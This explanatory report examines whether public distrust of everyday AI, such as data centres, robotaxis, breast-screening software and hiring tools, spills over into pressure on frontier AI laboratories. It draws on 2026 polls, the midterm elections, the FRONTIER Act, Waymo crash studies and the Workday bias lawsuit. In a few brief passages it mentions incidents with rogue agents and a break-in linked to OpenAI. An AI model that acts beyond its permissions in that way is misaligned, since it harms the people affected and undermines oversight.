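At either company, a modest loss of investor confidence harms research more than the lost subscriptions. Investors pay for training long before the model earns anything, so they care more about what a company might earn in five years than about this year's cancellations. They might readily cover the lost revenue if they expected businesses to buy what consumers had stopped buying. The company would then have a stronger reason to develop enterprise agents, which the public seldom sees.

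Hostility may not reduce AI companies' income from consumers. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of people who used AI almost every day fell from 22 per cent in early spring to 16 per cent in summer, while the share who had not used it in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Opposition to data centres was growing over the same period, but the decline in use may be seasonal, because schools and many offices are quieter in summer. Customers who leave one AI company may also subscribe to another, which moves the research money to a different laboratory.

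### Investors and training plans

Some financial analysts already think public hostility is hurting the AI industry. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts who call it "a binding constraint, particularly around data center buildout", and reports that Jefferies, another bank, thinks the setbacks are reducing investors' confidence. In the days after the Texas election, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computers to AI companies, fell by almost 19 per cent, and Oracle's fell by 9 per cent. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for the next data centre. But Vistra, a Texas power producer, also fell by 19 per cent, so investors may have been reacting to the prospect of new energy policies as much as to the moratorium. Capital spending has nevertheless kept rising.

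There is no documented case of a laboratory cancelling, shrinking or postponing a training run because of public hostility. The closest thing to a public reaction came from Musk, who wrote after Hinojosa won that data centres in space looked like an attractive alternative. But she had not named any project of his that she would stop, and SpaceX received its air permit the same month. A case could easily have gone unrecorded, since laboratories don't publish their training schedules. To find one, researchers would need the original plan for a training run, the date its data centre was supposed to open, and proof that opposition, rather than a shortage of electrical transformers, kept it from opening.

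## Whether everyday distrust becomes support for regulating frontier AI

Blocking data centres is an indirect way to restrain an AI laboratory. Voters could do so more directly by electing legislators who regulate frontier models, including those that companies don't release. Such laws would count as spillover only if distrust of everyday AI helped get them passed.

### Fear of catastrophe

Most Americans say they worry about an AI catastrophe, but more of them worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported on 30 September 2026, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults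 from the same month, in which most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

The laws people want might depend on which risk they fear. Someone who mainly fears misuse might be satisfied if companies kept dangerous models from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, even if employees still used them. Someone who fears autonomous agents has more reason to want rules on what companies do with models internally.

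Two other polls from the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections covered similar fears and what to do about them. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes an October survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

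| Subject of the question | Answers | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI as a threat to human survival | 38% very concerned; 35% somewhat; 25% not so or not at all | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Efforts of AI companies to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not gone far enough | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 |
| Government's role in keeping AI under human control | About 80% call it extremely or very important | AP-NORC, October 2026 |
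| Independent safety standards for AI developers, even if these slow development | 86% support; 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| What US companies should do about the pace of AI | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing; 13% a bad thing | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 |
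| Current speed of AI development | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow | AP-NORC, October 2026 |

Whether fear of catastrophe has grown is less clear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found no strong evidence that it had by late 2025. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they had no obvious reason to understate this fear. They put concern about loss of control at a steady level of about 60 per cent across various polls, and cite others in which concern about AI's harms had fallen.

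Quinnipiac's 73 per cent doesn't prove that fear has risen since the surveys behind the 60 per cent figure. One of those surveys, in June 2025, covered Britain, France, Germany and Poland as well as the United States. Quinnipiac questioned only Americans, more than a year later and soon after several incidents with rogue agents. The wording matters too, because Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person can be somewhat concerned about that while thinking it very unlikely.

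Repeating the same question is a better way to measure change, and answers to the few repeated questions changed little. The share of Reuters/Ipsos respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, with a margin of error of three points. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent in September, barely changed from March. The summer's incidents may have made people more afraid of frontier AI, but they don't seem to have changed everyday distrust much.

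### Support for rules

More people want AI safety standards than worry about human survival. Even if all of the 73 per cent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival supported independent standards, another 13 per cent of the sample supported standards without that concern. Their reason could be distrust of everyday AI, or distrust of the companies, since 74 per cent of the sample had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

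Quinnipiac asked about companies that are "developing AI systems", so the standards could apply to a laboratory before it releases anything. The question also included a tradeoff, which many poll questions about regulation omit. But it did not specify who would set the standards or whether they would cover a model the company never sells.

Polls by campaign groups should be read with more caution. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, reported in October 2025 that 64 per cent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent chose to stop, but that poll asked about "powerful" systems and let people choose to slow down instead. CBS News found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely.

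The same caution applies to the polls by ControlAI and the AI Policy Institute, both of which want tighter limits on advanced AI. Pollsters with no stake in the matter also find that large majorities of Americans support safety rules, so that finding doesn't depend on these two groups. Support for outright bans, though, seems to vary widely with small changes in the question.

### Whether one worry leads to the other

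Worries about jobs and worries about catastrophe often go together. In the CBS News survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, and concern about jobs was especially strong among those who wanted the government to restrict AI. Age and party made less difference. The Los Angeles Times article quotes a Minnesota truck driver who mainly fears that driverless trucks will take his job, but who also brings up *The Terminator*, the film in which robots set out to kill everyone.

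His fear of driverless trucks might have led him to fear runaway AI, or a lifetime of films about killer robots might have made the trucks seem more sinister. Both fears might instead share another cause. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that many people see AI as one part of an economic and political system that isn't working for them. They note that people on lower incomes trust institutions less and worry more about AI. If this grievance is the cause, good or bad experiences with hiring software might do little to change anyone's support for regulating frontier models.

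Experiments can separate these possibilities, but the best ones so far were designed to test something else. Critics of AI companies often argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this argument between February and June 2024. They had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

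Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, or how much they would matter. Only the third experiment included all three ratings.

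The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger.

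There was also slight evidence that fear of one kind of risk can increase fear of the other. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harms. The effect was smaller in the third experiment and no longer significant after correction.

Hoes and Gilardi's statistical analysis sorted people's ratings of existential and immediate risks into two separate groups. This suggests that someone who complains about biased software isn't simply expressing a fear of runaway AI in different words. The two concerns may still be related, as height and weight are.

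Spillover requires an effect in the opposite direction, from everyday harms to concern about frontier AI or support for regulating it. One group in these experiments read only about immediate harms, but the article focuses on the distraction argument and gives no estimate of how those headlines affected fear of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so other researchers could calculate one. A more direct test would show some participants a story about hiring software that wrongly rejects applicants, then ask all participants whether officials should audit models that companies use only internally. Even this would measure the effect of a few minutes' reading, whereas distrust of everyday AI builds up over years.

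Legislatures may also behave differently from individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. A congressional committee with a handful of technical staff may have to choose between hearings on chatbots and hearings on pandemics, so everyday complaints could push frontier AI off its agenda even if voters care about both.

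### What campaigners should talk about

Campaigners who want frontier AI regulated disagree about whether to frighten people. Trippenbach and colleagues think they should talk mostly about jobs and children. They argue that warnings about extinction are less effective because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers unconnected to their own lives.

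An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of the public.

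Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, although they could kill as many people as runaway AI would in most scenarios. Americans also told YouGov in April 2026 that public AI tools should not give instructions for making weapons. People may therefore respond to catastrophic risks if they can picture the weapon and the person using it.

The test only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade some people. Calling a message compelling also takes less effort than writing to a representative. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger of losing them to politics, often because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be a better subject for a political campaign than jobs. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press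 covered suicides linked to chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about everyday harms to create demand for "structural measures" against AI risk in general. This is the least certain part of their argument. A parent angry about a chatbot might be satisfied with age checks, and a worker who fears for his job with a retraining scheme. Neither measure would affect a model that a laboratory uses for its own research.

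One answer is to put both kinds of protection in the same law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan for popular chatbots that children might use. Support for protecting children could have helped pass the frontier rules, much as the EU's bill on hiring and policing came to include frontier models. The Utah bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House came out against it.

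The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to spread concern about AI and extinction with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a 2023 interview with the website UnHerd, he welcomed the new attention to AI's risks but said he had begun to worry that it might go too far. He thought it unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, that the world would never develop advanced AI. He would consider that outcome a tragedy, because he believes that any really great future requires advanced AI.

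Bostrom fears that public hostility to familiar AI could carry over to the most advanced systems, while Trippenbach and colleagues want to use that same effect. They disagree about whether anyone could control the hostility once it spread. The polls give Bostrom some reassurance, since most Americans want AI to slow down rather than stop. But voters don't always get to choose the moderate option. In November 2026 Ohio's voters approved an outright ban on building data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). A ban like that affects a cancer-screening service as well as a model that could design a virus.

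### What voters acted on

Politicians can ignore a majority that doesn't care much. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public ranks an issue this low, lobbyists and officials mostly decide what happens to it.

AI had become a much more prominent issue by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Other accounts of the poll describe the question as covering "AI and data centers" together, so it can't show how much either mattered by itself. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked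 higher.

Local complaints probably explain much of the 56 per cent. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo asked 1,000 Americans about data centres in August 2026, and 65 per cent opposed having one in their community. In open-ended answers, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, which is the kind of answer we would expect from spillover. Voters across the country approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that restricted data centres, but they had no comparable set of measures on frontier models.

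The election gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. The survey researchers found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that opposition to data centres caused those votes. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, and some voters may have adopted the view of a candidate they already liked. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

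Campaign spending is also hard to interpret. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. But the largest crypto group spent $166 million of the $250 million, so the losses reflect that industry's choice of candidates more than voters' views on AI.

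Two groups campaigned specifically over AI regulation. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, spent more than $63 million to support stricter rules, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million to support lighter ones. Forty-one of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), but many had safe seats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both groups mostly stayed out of the general election and spent their money on primaries.

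Election results for state legislators who wrote AI bills are closer to a test of whether frontier regulation wins votes. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, even though Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado both won seats in Congress. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. Their districts and opponents differed too much for four results to prove anything, but writing an AI bill evidently didn't prevent a politician from winning.

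Politicians seem to be responding to public distrust of AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. NDTV Profit quotes Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, as saying members of Congress will be much more afraid of voters than of the industry's money. If he is right, everyday distrust can help frontier regulation even if hardly any voters ask for it, because distrust makes siding with AI companies look politically dangerous.

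### Congress before and after the election

Congress refused the industry a major concession well before AI became an election issue. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026 the administration and six technology companies agreed on the White House accord, which is voluntary and creates no new legal duties for laboratories.

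The main federal bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan among the original co-sponsors. It applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk among the bill's main requirements, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

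The bill would also give the government power over laboratories similar to the California DMV's power over robotaxis. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Because the power covers development and internal use, it would apply even to models that no customer had used.

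Everyday distrust probably did not produce the bill. Obernolte introduced it more than three months before the election and two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, and two days is very little time to write such a detailed bill. His stated aims included preventing a patchwork of state laws, and the original text would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits, incident reports and transparency about risk. Technology companies had long wanted a single national standard, so people who were not worried about catastrophe also had reason to support the bill.

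The changes since the election are better evidence of spillover. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version also expands incident reporting and adds audits of recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI). Obernolte had not agreed to these changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

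Trahan can consider requiring audits of recursive self-improvement because her party will control the House from January, and anger about AI and data centres may have contributed to its victory. But voters did not ask for these audits, and probably few have heard of recursive self-improvement. The idea came from people who study frontier AI, and the summer's incidents had made it more urgent. Everyday distrust may have given Trahan a larger majority and more freedom to take on the companies. This would be a weaker kind of spillover than voters themselves demanding frontier regulation, but it could lead to the same law.

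Other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would forbid companies to release superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public from it. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, so it covers the kind of work that worries safety researchers most. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

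Congress has moved faster on the problems that voters can see. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from some of the costs of data centres. The bill still needs a final vote. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First supported, promised after the election to regulate chatbots and set national transparency standards. A legislator with limited time could satisfy many angry constituents with the electricity and chatbot measures and never get to regulating frontier models.

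Blocking a frontier law also takes far fewer votes than passing one. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they will need at least four Republicans. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point about the 60 votes after the election. If Trump vetoed the law, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, respectively 11 and about 31 more than the Democrats have.

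Some Republicans might supply those votes. In the AP-NORC survey, about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about three-quarters of Democrats, and most people in both parties thought it important to keep AI under human control. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It has more than two dozen members and plans to investigate AI malfunctions and help write bills. Lawmakers agree less about who should be in charge. Some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

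Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December. Trahan had not released the full text of her revised bill by then. Much depends on whether the revised bill keeps the emergency power over internal use, and on how much information the government would receive with it. The Commerce Secretary could order a laboratory to stop using a model only after learning that it was dangerous, and learning this would usually require an audit or an incident report from inside the company.

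## What is lost and gained by slowing visible uses

Public distrust slows robotaxis, medical software and hiring tools whether or not Congress ever regulates frontier models. Calling these the wrong things to slow assumes that delaying them does more harm than good. That may be true of only some uses, because software that poses no catastrophic risk can still injure a patient or reject a qualified applicant.

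### How safely Waymo drives

Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study led by Waymo researchers, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

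Researchers outside the company reached similar results. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read the reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. It had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, 81 per cent fewer than the 1.49 for human drivers. The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

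The result varies by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent above, although that figure is based on two crashes. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported also takes judgment, and the company's descriptions were often vague. It is unknown whether anyone was hurt in seven of Waymo's 64 crashes. Even if someone was hurt in all seven, Waymo's injury rate would be about 72 per cent below the human rate.

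Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so part of the gap in injuries comes from having fewer people to injure rather than from better driving. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, but a robotaxi mostly replaces a taxi or an Uber, whose driver is probably sober. The real improvement may therefore be smaller than the measured gap.

Neither study can show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Teoh and colleagues' data imply that human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. The results exclude freeways, so they can't be used to judge whether California was right to bar Waymo from freeways in November 2026. They also apply only to Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports driverless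 crashes to the federal government, but it lacks mileage data, so it can compare types of crash but not crash rates. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, described Waymo's cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

### What a delay costs

If a delay keeps robotaxis off the road and people drive those miles instead, the number of injury crashes that the robotaxis would have prevented is

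(human injury rate − robotaxi injury rate) × miles forgone

If opposition keeps 2,000 robotaxis out of a city for a year, and each would have driven 50,000 miles, the city forgoes 100 million robotaxi miles. The table applies to that distance the IIHS rates and the newer rates on Waymo's website, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026.

| Source of the rates | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Crashes prevented over 100 million miles |
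|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, any injury | 1.49 | 0.28 | 121 |
| Waymo, any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 310 |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 20 |

Waymo and IIHS both put the reduction in injury crashes at just over 80 per cent, but their estimates of how many crashes a delay would allow differ by a factor of about 2.5. Waymo's crash rate for human drivers is much higher, mainly because the company assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police and adds them in, and because it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier. With these adjustments, its human rate for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS, which included Oakland and other surrounding areas, got 1.27. Estimating how many crashes a delay would allow requires these absolute rates, which are the least certain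 part of the evidence.

The delays described earlier would have done much less harm than the table suggests. Waymo's 2026 expansion in California took 144 days longer to approve than its previous one. If the company would otherwise have put 200 extra cars on the road, each driving 150 miles a day, the delay kept them from driving 4.3 million miles and preventing between 5 and 13 injury crashes. The fleet size and daily mileage are invented, and distrust probably caused only part of the wait. The harm would be smaller still if Waymo had few cars to spare and sent them to another city in the meantime, where they would prevent crashes instead.

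The calculation also assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is far safer than a car. But at the IIHS rates, robotaxis would prevent injuries overall if at least a fifth of their miles replaced human driving. Congestion is a stronger objection, because even a car that never crashes takes up road space. Crash rates also don't reflect incidents in which a robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

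### Launching before the cars are nearly perfect

Most versions of this argument go back to *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Groves modelled road deaths under two policies. One allowed driverless cars to be sold once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other delayed sales until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. The early policy saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled, partly because people would ride in somewhat safer cars during years when they would otherwise drive themselves. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* puts the difference at hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years, and at more than half a million in the worst case for waiting.

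RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had already raised the main objection a year earlier, noting that early deployment could help developers improve their cars faster, but that an inevitable crash could cause a public backlash. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and in 2023 a Cruise car crashed. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both companies' driverless programmes.

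Whether the objection succeeds depends on how safe the early cars are. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 injuries a year on the roads in question, and a fully developed robotaxi would prevent 80 of them. Launching a car that is 10 per cent safer than human drivers two years early prevents 20 injuries. If the launch causes a backlash that postpones the better car by a year, 80 more people are hurt. The early launch is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a backlash is below one in four. If the early car already prevents 80 injuries a year, launching it two years early prevents 160, which is worthwhile even if a backlash is certain to cause a one-year delay.

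Waymo's record on city streets is much closer to the second case. The backlashes so far have also hurt particular companies more than the whole industry, since Waymo kept expanding after both crashes. Given that record, the fear that a Waymo is more likely than a human driver to injure someone on an ordinary city street looks misplaced. The same fear is harder to dismiss when a company publishes no mileage, or when a Waymo is near construction zones and school buses, where regulators have found specific faults. Good average safety doesn't excuse those faults, but a regulator can order a company to fix them without keeping its cars out of a city for a year.

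### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Germany's nuclear phase-out shows how much harm a country can do by giving up a feared technology without comparing it with its replacement. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months and set dates for closing the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, because power companies burned more coal and other fossil fuels.

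To get this figure, they used hourly data on power plants to predict what each would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They then estimated how much extra pollution people breathed and how many deaths it would cause. Each step could be wrong. The reactors might have needed expensive repairs or closed anyway, and researchers disagree about how many deaths a small rise in pollution causes. In the 2022 journal version, the economists put the total cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, down from about $12 billion in the working paper. Deaths still accounted for most of it.

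On the 1,100 figure, safety alone could justify the phase-out only if the reactors would otherwise have killed at least 1,100 people a year on average. That would require, for example, an accident that killed 10,000 people about every nine years. In 2005, a group of United Nations agencies estimated that radiation from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident so far, might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to it. People also had reasons besides deaths to oppose reactors, such as nuclear waste and the prospect of abandoning a contaminated town.

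Nobody can identify the Germans who died from the extra coal smoke, or the pedestrians whom delayed robotaxis would have avoided hitting. The two cases differ in their worst outcomes, however. A reactor accident could make a region uninhabitable, so Germans who feared one were weighing the risk of a real disaster against steady pollution. A bad software update might cause many crashes at once across a robotaxi fleet, but it is hard to see how the fleet could do damage on that scale.

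### Breast screening and a sepsis alarm

The best evidence on medical AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Normally, two radiologists read every scan. For about half of the 105,934 women in the trial, software first rated each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the scans rated 1 to 9 and two read those rated 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

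The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal scan and before the next one is due. Many of these are cancers that screening missed. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The rate with AI was 12 per cent lower, but the difference was roughly 11 women (82 against 93), which chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was better than standard reading or acceptably close to it, and the result met that standard. It did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline implies that it did.

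Other results favour the AI more clearly. According to Epocrates, screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 per cent without it, and 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups correctly got a normal result. The ASCO Post reports that AI-supported screening found 29 per cent more cancers and gave radiologists 44 per cent less reading. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the woman ill, so finding them may have led to needless treatment. But Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* says that fewer of the interval cancers were advanced or aggressive with AI support, which suggests that at least some of the extra detections mattered.

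An earlier analysis of the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. If the result held elsewhere, a programme that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers in its first year with AI support. Missing those cancers because distrust delayed AI support would be a serious loss, but Quinnipiac's question about medical scans showed that most people already accept this arrangement. A radiologist read every scan in the trial, so it gives no reason to think that people who want a doctor involved are wrong.

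Hospitals can also adopt medical AI too quickly. Epic, which sells electronic health records, supplied hundreds of American hospitals with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis. It raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it rated the patient with sepsis as higher-risk 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and the 76 to 83 per cent Epic had reported. Epic disputed the study's method and later revised the model.

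False alarms take nurses and doctors away from other patients, and staff who see too many may start to ignore the real ones. A delay would have done some good if hospitals had used the time to test Epic's model on their own patients. But public distrust could hardly have caused a delay, because patients didn't know the model was running. Distrust of medical AI is misplaced if it keeps a well-tested system from radiologists, but there is little sign that it does. Hospitals that bought a system like Epic's should have been more distrustful of it.

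### Bias in hiring software

Tests of hiring software give conflicting results. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington had three language models rank real CVs for real job advertisements, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests and names associated with Black people in 9 per cent. A 2025 study of about 361,000 invented CVs found smaller and more mixed effects. Five widely used models gave women slightly higher scores than men with the same experience, but gave Black men lower ones. These differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points.

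These experiments tested general models, and a commercial product may behave differently. But they show that the direction of the bias can change from model to model, so one audit can't clear hiring software in general. An employer has to test the product it uses for the jobs it fills.

Applicants would still face bias if companies stopped using hiring software. When economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to large American companies, names associated with Black people reduced the chance of a reply by about two percentage points. But software used by hundreds of companies can reject the same person at all of them, while a biased manager affects only one department.

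Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

Workday argued that the employers made the decisions, but the court disagreed that this settled the matter. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday can legally count as the employers' "agent" if they handed it their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The maker of hiring software can therefore be liable along with its customers. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead on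 behalf of applicants aged 40 or over across the country. Workday told the court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR.

The age claim relies on *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. In January 2026 Workday argued that federal age law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reports that in June the judge also allowed claims under California law. Workday had objected that the law doesn't cover out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs, but she held that the company could be liable for what it did at its California headquarters.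 None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

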